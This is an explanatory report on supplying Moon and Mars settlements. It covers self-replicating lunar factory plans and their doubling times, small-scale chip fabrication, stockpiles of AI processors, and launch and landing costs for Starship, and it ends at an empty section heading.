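Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people needs about 30,000 tonnes of equipment, or 300 deliveries of 100 tonnes each. Builders might avoid most of those deliveries by sending a seed factory, a first set of machines that they hope will grow into a larger industry. At first, the factory would mainly make more machines. In ten years it would grow about a thousandfold if it doubled in size every year, but only fourfold if it doubled every five years.

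### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's factory

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could copy itself. His design has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that operates both. The constructor builds a second machine from a description of the first. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine so that it can copy itself too.

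Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine takes its parts from a store of ready-made components, but a factory on the Moon would also have to make the components from lunar soil. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) concludes that a useful physical version of von Neumann's machine would need considerable computing power and highly sophisticated manufacturing.

In 1980, a summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center outlined a self-replicating factory for the Moon. Its 100-tonne seed had equipment including 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, 2016). The factory could copy itself in a year, according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024).

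Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, estimates that the factory could make 80 per cent of a copy's mass, a share known as closure, so each copy would need 20 tonnes of parts from Earth. That is manageable for the first copy. But if every factory copied itself every year, the 512 factories built in the tenth year would need 10,240 tonnes of imports. Even at 99 per cent closure, they would need 512 tonnes.

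*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory with this dependence. It would make simple machines and parts, while Earth would supply most of the complicated machinery. People would run a factory on the Moon remotely and one on Mars on site. This could be a good way to build a settlement, but the factory would stop growing if a catastrophe on Earth ended the deliveries.

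### Six generations of machines

Metzger and three co-authors at NASA's Kennedy Space Center wanted to reach full closure without launching a complete factory. They would start with a set of machines too limited to copy itself and have each generation build a more capable one.

The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. It consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. It draws 64 kilowatts and produces 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

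The second generation is worse than the first. Its metal comes from a crude refinery, so its parts have to be thicker, and each machine weighs 2.5 times as much as the imported original. Metzger and colleagues compare this stage to the technology of the 1700s. Later generations refine better materials and make more of their own electronics, with computer chips last:

| Generation | Weight of a machine compared with the imported one | Target for electronics made on the Moon | Who controls the robots |
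|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | None | Operators, mostly on Earth |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 times | A few simple components by 2.5 | Operators on Earth |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% | Operators on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | Same | 95% | Robots, closely supervised |
| 5 | Same | 99% | Robots, loosely supervised |
| 6 | Same | 100% | Robots, almost alone |

In the main cases, each generation lasts two years. If the machines always work at full speed, builders launch 41 tonnes in all and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry and 100,000 robots. If the machines average half that rate, which leaves time for experiments and slow assembly, builders launch 12 tonnes and end up with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 robots. The final industry is about 250 times smaller because each generation has less industry with which to build the next. In both cases the first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes,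 and most of the remaining launched mass is robots and electronics.

The robots also have to assemble what the printers make. Metzger and colleagues allow four weeks of one robot's work per machine at first, rising to eight weeks for the more complex machines of the sixth generation. If the robots take three times as long, the launched mass in the full-speed case doubles to 83 tonnes, because Earth has to send more robots early on. Making each generation last longer instead adds six to eight years.

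### What sets the doubling time

The first set's eight printers, each making half a kilogram of parts an hour, produce 4 kilograms an hour. Solar panels on a high ridge near a lunar pole might power them for 70 per cent of the year's 8,766 hours, enough to make 24.5 tonnes of parts. The second set weighs 2.5 times 7.7 tonnes, or about 19 tonnes, so the first set could make that weight of parts in a little over nine months. From the fourth generation on, a set weighs 7.7 tonnes again and would take less than four months.

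These times depend on a printing speed that was optimistic when Metzger and colleagues chose it. They report that printers then on sale made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. They also say that a site nearer the equator would have power 40 per cent of the time. Turyshev tested the slower printing and the reduced hours of power, and added the possibility that a fifth of the parts fail inspection.

Wear also slows growth. Suppose a factory makes a fraction *u* of its own mass each year, turns all of it into new machines, and loses a fraction δ of its mass to wear. It then grows at a rate of *u* − δ a year and doubles in ln 2/(*u* − δ) years. The table below applies this formula to Turyshev's output figures at two rates of wear. The first, 5 per cent a year, is about the average for the equipment in the Mars settlement. The second, 25 per cent, might be more realistic for machines that dig in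 abrasive dust.

| Case | Usable parts per year | Time to make the 19-tonne second set | Later doubling time, 5% wear | Later doubling time, 25% wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 24.5 tonnes | 9 months | 2.6 months | 2.8 months |
| A fifth of parts rejected | 19.6 tonnes | 12 months | 3.3 months | 3.6 months |
| Power 40% of the time | 14.0 tonnes | 16 months | 4.7 months | 5.3 months |
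| Printers at 0.1 kg an hour | 4.9 tonnes | 3.9 years | 14 months | 21 months |
| All three changes | 2.2 tonnes | 8.6 years | 2.9 years | 16 years |

Wear could stop a slow factory from growing, though it makes little difference to a fast one. With all three changes, a mature set makes 29 per cent of its own mass a year. If 25 per cent wears out each year, only 4 per cent is left for growth. The factory shrinks if its machines last less than about three and a half years on average.

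The table also assumes, optimistically, that the factory makes exactly the parts it needs and that robots assemble them without delay. Metzger and colleagues are more cautious about wear and retire nearly all the machines after one generation. If the first set lasts two years, it has to make its 19-tonne successor in that time, which it could not do with slow printers. They calculate that each generation might then have to work for up to ten years, with failures and labour costs rising.

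Sending more printers would help only up to a point, because the factory has to reproduce the printers as well. A 300-kilogram printer making 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70 per cent of the time, needs about six months to print its own weight. Metzger and colleagues give three months, which fits their smaller, 169-kilogram model. They would prefer to print moulds and cast the parts in iron or aluminium, and they expect casting to reach 1 kilogram an hour easily. But the first set's refinery and plastics plant together supply only 4.15 kilograms of material an hour, so faster shaping would also require a bigger refinery.

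Power could be another limit. The first set uses 8.4 kilowatts per tonne of equipment. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) assumes 2 megawatts for a 20-tonne factory module on the Moon, or 100 kilowatts per tonne. If that figure is closer, the first set would need about 770 kilowatts instead of 64. The two papers also differ on materials. Metzger and colleagues think the Moon has every element that industry needs, whereas the 2025 paper's module reaches full closure only with material from asteroids.

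### When wear outruns supply

Turyshev shows how wear slows the growth of a settlement that starts with 3,000 tonnes of equipment, needs 30,000 and receives 3,000 a year. If nothing wore out, the settlement would reach 30,000 tonnes in nine years. With the average wear of 5 per cent a year, it takes about 13. Across the range of equipment lifetimes Turyshev considers, it takes from 11 to 60 years.

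With only 1,000 tonnes supplied a year, the settlement never reaches its target, because the more equipment it has, the more wears out each year. At 19,900 tonnes of equipment, the losses equal the entire supply. If nothing wore out, the settlement would reach its target in 27 years.

A factory that reproduces itself could escape this ceiling because its output keeps rising. On the original assumptions, the settlement would need about 122 mature sets to produce 3,000 tonnes a year, and one set could grow to that number in about a year and a half. With slow printers and 5 per cent wear, the settlement would need 611 sets, and reaching that number would take 11 years. With all three changes in the table, it would take 30 years at 5 per cent wear and 170 years at 25 per cent. These times exclude the work of building the first set that can make all its own parts.

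Turyshev therefore adds the condition that production must keep up with wear and growth for each essential kind of equipment separately, which a calculation based on total weight can miss. If the factory makes enough frames and tanks to double every year but only enough motors to replace the worn-out ones, it cannot add working robots.

A less ambitious plant, such as Turyshev's factory for a single family of products, could save a lot of freight without reproducing itself. Importing 100 tonnes of the products a year would take 1,000 tonnes of deliveries over ten years. With the factory, the total falls to 419 tonnes: 123 for the plant and its power supply, 150 for finished products imported during the three years production takes to reach its full rate, 85 for process materials and 61 for other support. The plant saves its own weight in imports in about three years.

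The saving depends on how good the products are. If they were as crude as the second generation on the Moon, 100 tonnes of them would do the work of only 40 tonnes from Earth. The ten-year total would then fall from 400 tonnes to about 329, a saving of 18 per cent instead of 58.

### What engineers have tested

Engineers have tested several of the machines separately. Metzger and colleagues based their chemical plants partly on oxygen plants that their team and its partners ran on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. They based the excavators on other field-tested prototypes. These short tests support the estimates of weight and output better than the estimates of lifetime.

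Robots can already build robots in a well-organised factory. Metzger quotes a description of a plant near Mount Fuji, run by the Japanese company Fanuc, where robots made about 50 new robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. But that plant does not mine its own metal, generate its own power or put up its own walls. It relies on other industries, and a seed factory would have to do their work itself.

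The robots would also need to learn from experience, because nobody has run a factory on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues think that robots with roughly the learning ability of a mouse would be enough to finish the six generations, and they expected such robots by 2030. This assumption has held up fairly well. Metzger describes a factory robot that taught itself to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin after one night of practice, and AI has improved a lot since then. But repairing a machine that has failed in an unexpected way is much harder than picking objects out of a bin.

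Metzger warns that without a crew nearby to find and fix faults, the model "may prove far too simplistic". A crewed lunar outpost would help, but it would weaken the plan to have robots prepare a settlement before anyone arrives. The warning applies even more to Mars, where operators on Earth could not step in quickly.

No one has yet tested the central assumption, that one set of machines can make most of the next set from local soil. In 2025, Wordsworth, Cherubim and colleagues wrote in *Applied Astrobiology* that even partly self-replicating robots "remain far from practical implementation". Turyshev is more hopeful about limited products, and thinks it credible that engineers could combine robotic assembly, printing and inspection into production lines within a few decades. An industry that runs unattended would also have to replace its precision parts and measuring instruments.

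### How fast could robots multiply on Earth?

If robots and AI did all the work, industry on Earth could also reproduce itself. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast, assuming that AI can do all the mental work humans do and can therefore operate robots. The estimate uses US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand.

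Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, partly because there would be no workers for extra factories. An automated economy could build robots to do the work and reinvest nearly everything it produced. If it reinvested half, its output would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because few autonomous robots exist, and electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

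Wassily Leontief, who invented the tables, used them in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But his forecast was for an economy with human workers, so it did not test whether robots could replace them.

Much of Binder's argument would not apply on the Moon. If robots on Earth could do 19 tasks out of 20, people could move to the twentieth, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. The Moon has no spare workers, so the one task robots couldn't do could stop a factory there. Earth also starts with all 402 industries, while the first lunar set has nine kinds of machine.

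*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases a faster estimate on profits. A robot that earned 200 per cent of its cost each year would pay for itself within six months, so the number of robots could double in months if owners spent the earnings on more of them. Those earnings would pay for rapid growth, but someone would still have to build the robots that fast.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. They call this trend unreliable because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product with sales of about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

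Denain and Rivière also looked for bottlenecks. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The world's supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of them. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, but a lunar factory would have to make its own reducers.

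Their figures describe factories that people run, and they mostly exclude the effect of robots building more robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models that effect separately because its strength is "presently unmeasured". The fastest forecasts depend on this effect, which nobody has yet measured even on Earth.

Musk expects even faster growth in space. In September 2026, he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow much faster than doubling every year until it reached natural limits (Rochefort, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*, 2026). A month earlier, he had suggested that robotic manufacturing on the Moon could help SpaceX grow to 1,000 times the size of the Earth's economy, though he admitted that the idea sounded "totally nuts" (Fortune, 2026).

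Metzger and colleagues are nearly as optimistic. They assume that the finished industry triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. At that rate, its energy use would grow from about a hundred-thousandth of that of the United States to more than the whole country's in 11 years. A mature lunar set could grow that fast with any one of the table's changes except the slower printers. With all three changes and light wear, it would double every three years, and the same growth would take about 50 years.

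## Can a small community make its own chips and electronics?

Electronics make up only about 5 per cent of the weight of the first machines that Metzger and colleagues would send to the Moon, or 390 kilograms out of 7.7 tonnes. But chips are the last thing their lunar industry would make for itself, because making them takes heavy, complicated equipment that robots would also have to reproduce. Any small community cut off from suppliers would face the same difficulty, and it would be worse for one that relied on AI, which runs on the most advanced chips.

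### Why the last 1 per cent matters

The Mars settlement of 1,000 people wears out about 1,510 tonnes of equipment a year. If it made 99 per cent of the replacements by weight, it would need only 15 tonnes of imports a year, and a single 100-tonne delivery would last more than six years. But those 15 tonnes could include all the controllers and sensors, and a 200-kilogram pump stops when a one-gram chip in its controller fails. Turyshev points out that a settlement without imports lasts only until its first essential supply runs out.

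Spares can postpone the failure, and the settlement needs fewer of them if it uses few designs. Suppose it has 10,000 control boards, 3 per cent of them fail at random each year, and the residents want a 99 per cent chance of never running short in five years without deliveries. If all the boards are identical, they need about 1,600 spares. If there are 200 designs, with 50 boards of each, they need about 4,000, because any one design could fail unusually often. Identical boards would also let residents take boards from less important machines to keep the air plant running.

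Spares cannot supply an industry that keeps growing. Metzger and colleagues tested their lunar model with no local electronics at all, and then with local electronics but no local chips. In both cases, the weight launched from Earth grew exponentially. Their fastest case ends with 100,000 robots, which would contain 1,500 tonnes of electronics at 15 kilograms per robot, while the whole plan launches only 41 tonnes. They conclude that even the "tiny computer chips alone" would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

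That is why their schedule raises the local share of electronics from 90 per cent in the third generation to 100 per cent in the sixth. Early machines make crude resistors and capacitors. The third generation builds circuit boards and cases but gets its chips from Earth. It also makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth generation uses to build dust-free laboratories for the first machines that print chips. Those machines run on imported chips, and local chip production starts only in the fifth generation.

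The timing of local chip-making strongly affects how much must be imported. Fivefold growth in the industry would leave shipments the same size if the imported share fell from 5 per cent to 1, but would make them five times larger if the share stayed at 5 per cent. Metzger and colleagues would slow the industry's growth if chip-making ran late. Their percentages are targets and are not based on the design of an actual chip plant. They expect robots eventually to build chip-printing machines on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth", though building them on Earth is difficult.

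### How a chip is made

A chip is a piece of silicon covered in transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. Making one takes five main stages:

1. A furnace uses carbon to strip the oxygen from quartz. A chemical plant turns the resulting silicon into a gas, distils it and turns it back into a solid, with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion.
2. Another furnace melts the silicon and slowly pulls out a single large crystal, which saws cut into thin discs called wafers.
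3. In lithography, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. A chemical bath then washes away part of the film.
4. Other machines etch the uncovered areas, add traces of boron or phosphorus, or lay down metal and insulation. The wafer goes back to lithography for each new layer.
5. Technicians test the finished chips, cut them apart and seal them in packages with electrical contacts.

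InchFab, an American company that designs small chip plants, lists tools for at least ten kinds of process, including two kinds of plasma etching, several ways of depositing films, heating in furnaces, lithography, wet cleaning and inspection. These processes consume very pure water, acids, solvents, light-sensitive film and gases containing silicon, chlorine or fluorine. A speck of dust larger than one of a chip's wires can ruin the chip, so most plants filter the air of entire rooms.

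Silicon is abundant on the Moon and Mars. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* describes how methane at 1,600°C could release it from enstatite, a common mineral. Passing electricity through molten salt would give much purer silicon, but even this would probably need more refining before it could be used in chips. The Moon also has a natural vacuum, which several of the chipmaking tools need. The speciality chemicals would be harder to supply, because each needs its own plant and raw materials.

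Older chip designs need far fewer suppliers. In the early 1970s, the smallest features on chips were about 10 micrometres wide, and a plant could print them with a lamp and a simple mask. The finest layers of today's chips need extreme ultraviolet light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML relies on specialised makers of mirrors and lasers. Even a breakthrough in lithography would replace little of this network. In TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an analyst describes a start-up's new X-ray method as "part of a process step among thousands". A settlement would do better to copy the chips of the 1970s or 1980s, which are good enough to run pumps, valves and motors.

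### Chip plants that fit in a room

The most convincing small chip plant is the "minimal fab", built in Japan. Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) describe it as a line of machines, each 29 centimetres wide, 45 deep and 144 high, that process wafers half an inch across. The machines keep each wafer in its own clean space, so the building needs no clean room. According to SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020), prices start at $5.8 million, compared with up to $10 billion for one of the largest plants of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

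The output is smaller in about the same proportion. The trade journal Nanoindustry gives Hara's figure of 10,000 wafers a week, which together have the same area as 17 of TSMC's 12-inch wafers. A TSMC plant can process about 23,000 of those a week.

Japan's space agency, JAXA, has used the line to make a prototype chip for spacecraft. Its *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reports that one of the agency's circuit engineers ran the machines and produced a working chip with about 1,000 transistors, and that the line is fully automated and takes no special skills to operate. This is encouraging for a settlement with few specialists, although JAXA drew on its experience of designing and making chips for many earlier spacecraft. The chip could also only store four bits of data and pass them on. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971,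 had about 2,300 transistors, and a single kilobyte of fast memory needs about 49,000.

The minimal fab also depends on ordinary chip plants. Lasers cut its small wafers from standard ones, and Nanoindustry notes that some necessary processes were not yet available. A settlement would need its own silicon refinery and crystal furnace, or a stock of wafers. Wafers are easy to store because a million half-inch ones, each 0.4 millimetres thick, would weigh only about 100 kilograms. Shen reports in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* that Japan has since revived the technology for teaching, so it has not yet been shown to be competitive in ordinary production.

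*Jim Keller startup Fab2 targets small-fab mass production* (Chang, 2026) reports that Atomic Semi, the chip designer Jim Keller's American company, has renamed itself Fab2. It hopes to make small chip plants in large numbers. Its co-founder, Sam Zeloof, is a pioneer of home-made chips, according to TechNews' *不做晶片、改「量產晶圓廠」，Jim Keller 的 Fab2 要顛覆台積電式製造模式* (2026). Home chip-makers show that one skilled person can carry out the basic steps, but they buy their wafers, chemicals and instruments from the industry a settlement would have lost. Fab2's progress is hard to judge. Zeloof announced a site of about 11,000 square metres, but Yam News' *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026) reports that state filings show a warehouse conversion of about 1,260 square metres.

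Lithography limits what all these plants can make, as InchFab's founder says in TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done*. The founder adds that electron beams can draw extremely fine patterns but work slowly. Speed matters much less to a settlement than to a company, and a beam that draws directly on the wafer needs no mask. The American company SecureFoundry claims in Yole Group's *Secure Foundry Redefines Chipmaking with Hyper Beam Array HBA Lithography System* that its machine can pattern a 100-millimetre wafer in 15 minutes with tens of thousands of beams. At that rate, if a chip had 20 layers and each wafer held 60 chips, one machine running all year could pattern about 105,000 chips. A settlement of 1,000 people could probably manage with far fewer chips.

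Keeping such a machine working is harder, because it contains advanced electronics of its own. 3DTested's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs* describes a shippable plant with the same problem. The plant would make power switches, a fairly simple product, in two clean rooms of 172 square metres each. But it needs about 2.7 megawatts, a seventh of the Mars settlement's supply, and the AI that automates some of its engineering runs on Nvidia processors, which the plant could not make for itself when they wore out.

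A chip plant is independent only if it can make the chips in its own controllers. The plants of the early 1970s show that this is possible, since they ran on electronics no better than the chips they made. But they employed many skilled people, and a settlement would want computers to do much of that work.

Some companies want to grow semiconductor crystals in orbit, where the molten material does not churn as it does under gravity, so the crystals may have fewer defects. This could improve the second of the five stages. It would not help a settlement that lacked lithography machines, and gravity on the Moon and Mars is strong enough to remove much of the advantage.

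### Electronics from lunar materials

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, would rather redesign the machines so that they need fewer parts that are hard to make. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes work on 3D-printing electric motors from basic materials as the key to a machine that could reproduce itself on the Moon. The machine would keep its instructions in magnetic core memory, which computers used until the 1970s. Each bit is stored as the direction of magnetism in a small ring, so one kilobyte takes 8,192 rings. This memory keeps its contents without power, resists radiation, and could supply the memory that a simple chip plant would struggle to make.

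A small community could obtain the materials. Ellery's *Technosignatures* paper explains how hot water can turn an iron-bearing mineral into magnetite, which is magnetic, and how acid can turn feldspar into the clay for porcelain. Porcelain can insulate wiring where plastic is scarce, as it did in old houses. The paper's general rule for a machine that makes all its own parts is to use as few materials, components and manufacturing processes as possible, which is almost the opposite of how the chip industry has developed.

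A small community could also build simple logic circuits without silicon. Vacuum tubes need only metal, glass or ceramic, and a vacuum. The American computer ENIAC, completed in 1945, used about 18,000 of them and 150 kilowatts. At that rate, a copy of Intel's first microprocessor built from tubes would draw 19 kilowatts, so tubes would suit a furnace controller better than a robot's onboard computer. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes mechanical control for some of its machines, because levers and cams are easier to make than electronics.

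Ellery argues in *Bio-Inspired Strategies Are Adaptable to Sensors Manufactured on the Moon* that designs borrowed from animals could make up for some limits of locally made robots. Such designs may be enough for a digger that follows a fixed routine, but they would not replace the AI systems that a small settlement would want as doctors, engineers and teachers.

### How many AI processors would a settlement need?

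A settlement cut off from Earth would have to run its AI on site, so it would need an open-weight model, one whose parameters (numerical settings) anyone can download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Its reported score on a test of practical computer work is 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives Kimi's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time. The full file takes up 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed.

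The larger data-centre processors hold 288 gigabytes each. Five could barely hold the compressed model, while eight, the usual number in one server, leave memory free for running it. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for each parameter in use, or 208 billion in total. If each processor runs at a tenth of its peak of 2,000 trillion operations a second, the eight together produce about 7,700 tokens a second, enough for about 150 robots or conversations at 50 tokens a second each.

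A settlement running 1,000 of these constantly would need seven servers, plus an eighth in reserve, for a total of 64 processors. At about 14 kilowatts each, the servers would use less than 1 per cent of the settlement's electricity. The robots would also need their own processors to control their movements.

Keeping 64 processors running for decades is more difficult. Data centres usually replace AI processors within several years because newer ones are more efficient, so there is little evidence about how today's will behave after twenty. Spares also deteriorate. Chips can last for decades in dry, sealed packages, but some capacitors dry out and flash memory gradually loses its charge. If N processors are in use, a fraction *f* of them fail each year, and a fraction *s* of the S spares go bad each year, the spares last

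T = (1/*s*) ln(1 + *s*S/(*f*N)) years.

If 5 per cent of working processors fail and 2 per cent of spares go bad each year (both rates are guesses), 160 spares could keep all 64 of the settlement's processors running for 35 years. As complete servers, those spares would weigh about 3 tonnes. If 10 per cent of working processors failed each year, the spares would last 20 years. At the lower failure rate, lasting a century would take about 1,020 spares, or 19 tonnes, and two centuries would take 8,600, or 160 tonnes. Stockpiling is therefore a good plan for one lifetime but not for several.

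Radiation should not shorten these times much indoors. The four metres of soil protecting the residents would also shield the servers, with about as much matter overhead as the air above a 4,000-metre mountain on Earth. Stray particles would still flip bits in memory, but error-correcting circuits can repair most of these faults. Chips in robots working outside would be at greater risk, since a single particle can occasionally destroy one. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars for almost three years with a processor designed for phones, which is encouraging, but it is only one machine.

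A refuge on Earth has a much easier task. Suppose it runs one server with eight processors for ten years, and 10 per cent of the processors fail each year. It would need 15 spares for a 99 per cent chance of keeping all eight running, and the equipment would weigh less than half a tonne in total. Afterwards, survivors could search abandoned data centres for more. A shared design fault or a corrupted copy of the model would be a bigger danger than wear.

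A Mars settlement whose advanced processors had all failed might still be able to run its AI slowly if it could make chips like those of the early 1990s. It would need about 670,000 memory chips of 16 megabits each to hold the compressed model. The electron-beam machine could pattern these in a little over six years, or in 25 if it stood idle half the time and half the chips were faulty. A thousand processors from the same period would produce a token about every three seconds if the work were divided among them perfectly. A doctor could get a 500-token answer in 26 minutes, but the AI would be too slow to control a robot's movements.

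## What would a Moon or Mars settlement cost?

Settlers would have to import whatever they could not make, which at first would be nearly everything except soil, oxygen and perhaps water. The cost of a settlement therefore depends on how much it weighs, how fast its equipment wears out, and the price of delivering each kilogram.

### How far launch prices have fallen

NASA spent about $1.5 billion on each flight of the Space Shuttle, which could carry 27,500 kilograms to low Earth orbit. SpaceX's Falcon 9 could carry 22,800 kilograms for an advertised $62 million when Jones (2018) compared the two in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*. The price per kilogram had fallen twentyfold, after staying roughly level from 1970 to 2000. Jones, a NASA engineer, credits simple design, in-house manufacturing and a small workforce more than reuse, which had saved little by 2018. SpaceX spent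 about $443 million developing the Falcon 9, while NASA estimated that its own usual approach would have cost $1.383 billion.

These figures assume a full rocket and cargo that doesn't need a separate spacecraft once in orbit. To deliver supplies to the International Space Station, a Falcon 9 also has to carry a Dragon capsule. That trip cost about $140 million for 6,000 kilograms, or $23,300 per kilogram, only a factor of four below the Shuttle's cost on the same route. Station deliveries are a better guide to settlement costs than satellite launches, because settlers' cargo would also need a spacecraft to land it.

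Published launch figures also mix up the price a customer pays, the company's own cost, and the cost it hopes to reach. SpaceX does not publish its cost per kilogram. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives the current Falcon 9 price and a target for Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) reports a more modest aim from the company's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, who said in August 2026 that Starship should cut launch costs to a tenth of the Falcon 9's.

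| Rocket | Dollars per kilogram to low orbit | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 54,500 | NASA's cost |
| Falcon 9, 2018 | 2,720 | Advertised price |
| Falcon Heavy, 2018 | About 1,400 | Advertised price |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | 2,700 to 3,000 | Price to customers |
| Starship, Johnsen's aim | About 270 to 300 | Target, if it applies per kilogram |
| Starship, stated target | 10 to 100 | Target |

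The lowest target assumes that a $90 million vehicle flies 100 times. Construction then costs $900,000 a flight, or $9 per kilogram with 100 tonnes aboard. If the vehicle lasts only ten flights, construction alone costs $90 per kilogram, before fuel, staff and repairs. SpaceX has also invested more than $15 billion in Starship, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Recovering that sum would add $15 per kilogram over a million tonnes of cargo, but $1,500 over 10,000 tonnes. Very low prices therefore depend on shipping an enormous amount of cargo, and no settlement exists yet to create that demand.

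SpaceX may not lower its prices even if its costs fall. New Space Economy notes that Falcon 9 prices rose as reuse matured. The Planetary Society's *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* describes American companies and government agencies as functionally dependent on SpaceX for launches, so the company faces little competitive pressure to pass on savings.

### Where Starship stands in December 2026

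Starship has flown 15 times, including four flights in 2026. The first 13 flights were suborbital. The fourteenth reached orbit on 28 September and came down north of Hawaii after three hours (Spaceflight Now (2026), *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii*). The fifteenth, on 13 November, also reached orbit, but SpaceX called off a plan to catch the booster and brought it down in the Gulf of Mexico (Dinner (2026), *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*). Each of these two flights carried 26 Starlink satellites, fewer than half the 60 the payload bay can hold.

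The next day, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the returning upper stage, as Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports. This was SpaceX's first such catch, so nobody yet knows how many times an upper stage can fly or how much work it will need between flights.

Starship burns most of its propellant getting to orbit, so tankers have to refill it before it can go further. SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside one ship. But by late August it had not tried to move propellant from one ship to another, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). Other spacecraft have refuelled in orbit since 1978, but with propellants that are easier to store. Starship needs hundreds of tonnes of liquid methane and oxygen, which boil away unless they are kept extremely cold.

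The number of tanker flights needed to refuel Starship is unsettled. *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* (Werner, 2026) gives 22 for a trip to the Moon. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026), published the same week, reports that the number is unknown and that the refuelling will take place in two different orbits.

Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey every 26 months, and the latest window opened in November 2026. In June, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) still repeated a plan to use it, but SpaceX sent none of the five. Only two Starships had reached orbit by mid-November, both on test flights that returned to Earth, and neither could have reached Mars without refuelling. SpaceX now aims to send its first uncrewed cargo no earlier than 2028, possibly with Tesla's humanoid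 Optimus robots on board, according to Fortune (2026).

### From orbit to the ground

The rocket equation, m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ), gives the propellant needed for a journey. Here m₀ is the ship's mass before it fires its engines, m₁ its mass afterwards, Δv the total change in speed and vₑ the speed of the exhaust. Leaving low Earth orbit for Mars takes about 3.8 kilometres per second. Landing might take only another 0.7, because the Martian air does most of the braking. With an exhaust speed of 3.7 kilometres per second, the ship's mass when it leaves orbit has to be 3.4 times its mass when it lands.

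If the ship weighs 120 tonnes empty and carries 100 tonnes of cargo, it needs about 520 tonnes of propellant, which would take six tanker flights carrying up to 100 tonnes each. Counting the ship's own launch, landing 100 tonnes on Mars would take seven launches, so each kilogram landed there would cost seven times as much as a kilogram delivered to orbit, even if no propellant boils away.

The Moon is closer but has no air to slow the ship. A one-way cargo flight needs a change in speed of about 5.9 kilometres per second, which takes nine tanker flights on the same assumptions. A lander that also has to bring a crew back off the surface needs more.

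The ship also adds to the cost of delivery. A tanker might fly every few days, but a ship that travels to Mars and back can make only one round trip every 26 months, so 100 trips would take 217 years. A $90 million ship that stays on Mars after one delivery adds $900 to the cost of each kilogram it carried, although settlers could use its steel and tanks. Using the ship for five deliveries reduces this to $180 per kilogram, but the settlers must produce hundreds of tonnes of propellant for each return flight.

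If each ship made five deliveries, landing cargo for $500 a kilogram would require launches to orbit at about $46 a kilogram, which is within SpaceX's stated target. If ships never returned, landing cargo for $5,000 a kilogram would require launches at about $590 a kilogram, a fifth of today's Falcon 9 price, or about $180 if each landing took 23 launches instead of seven. Landing cargo for $5,000 a kilogram therefore looks achievable if Starship does roughly what Johnsen expects, but reaching $500 would require nearly everything to go right.

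### A million people and a million tonnes

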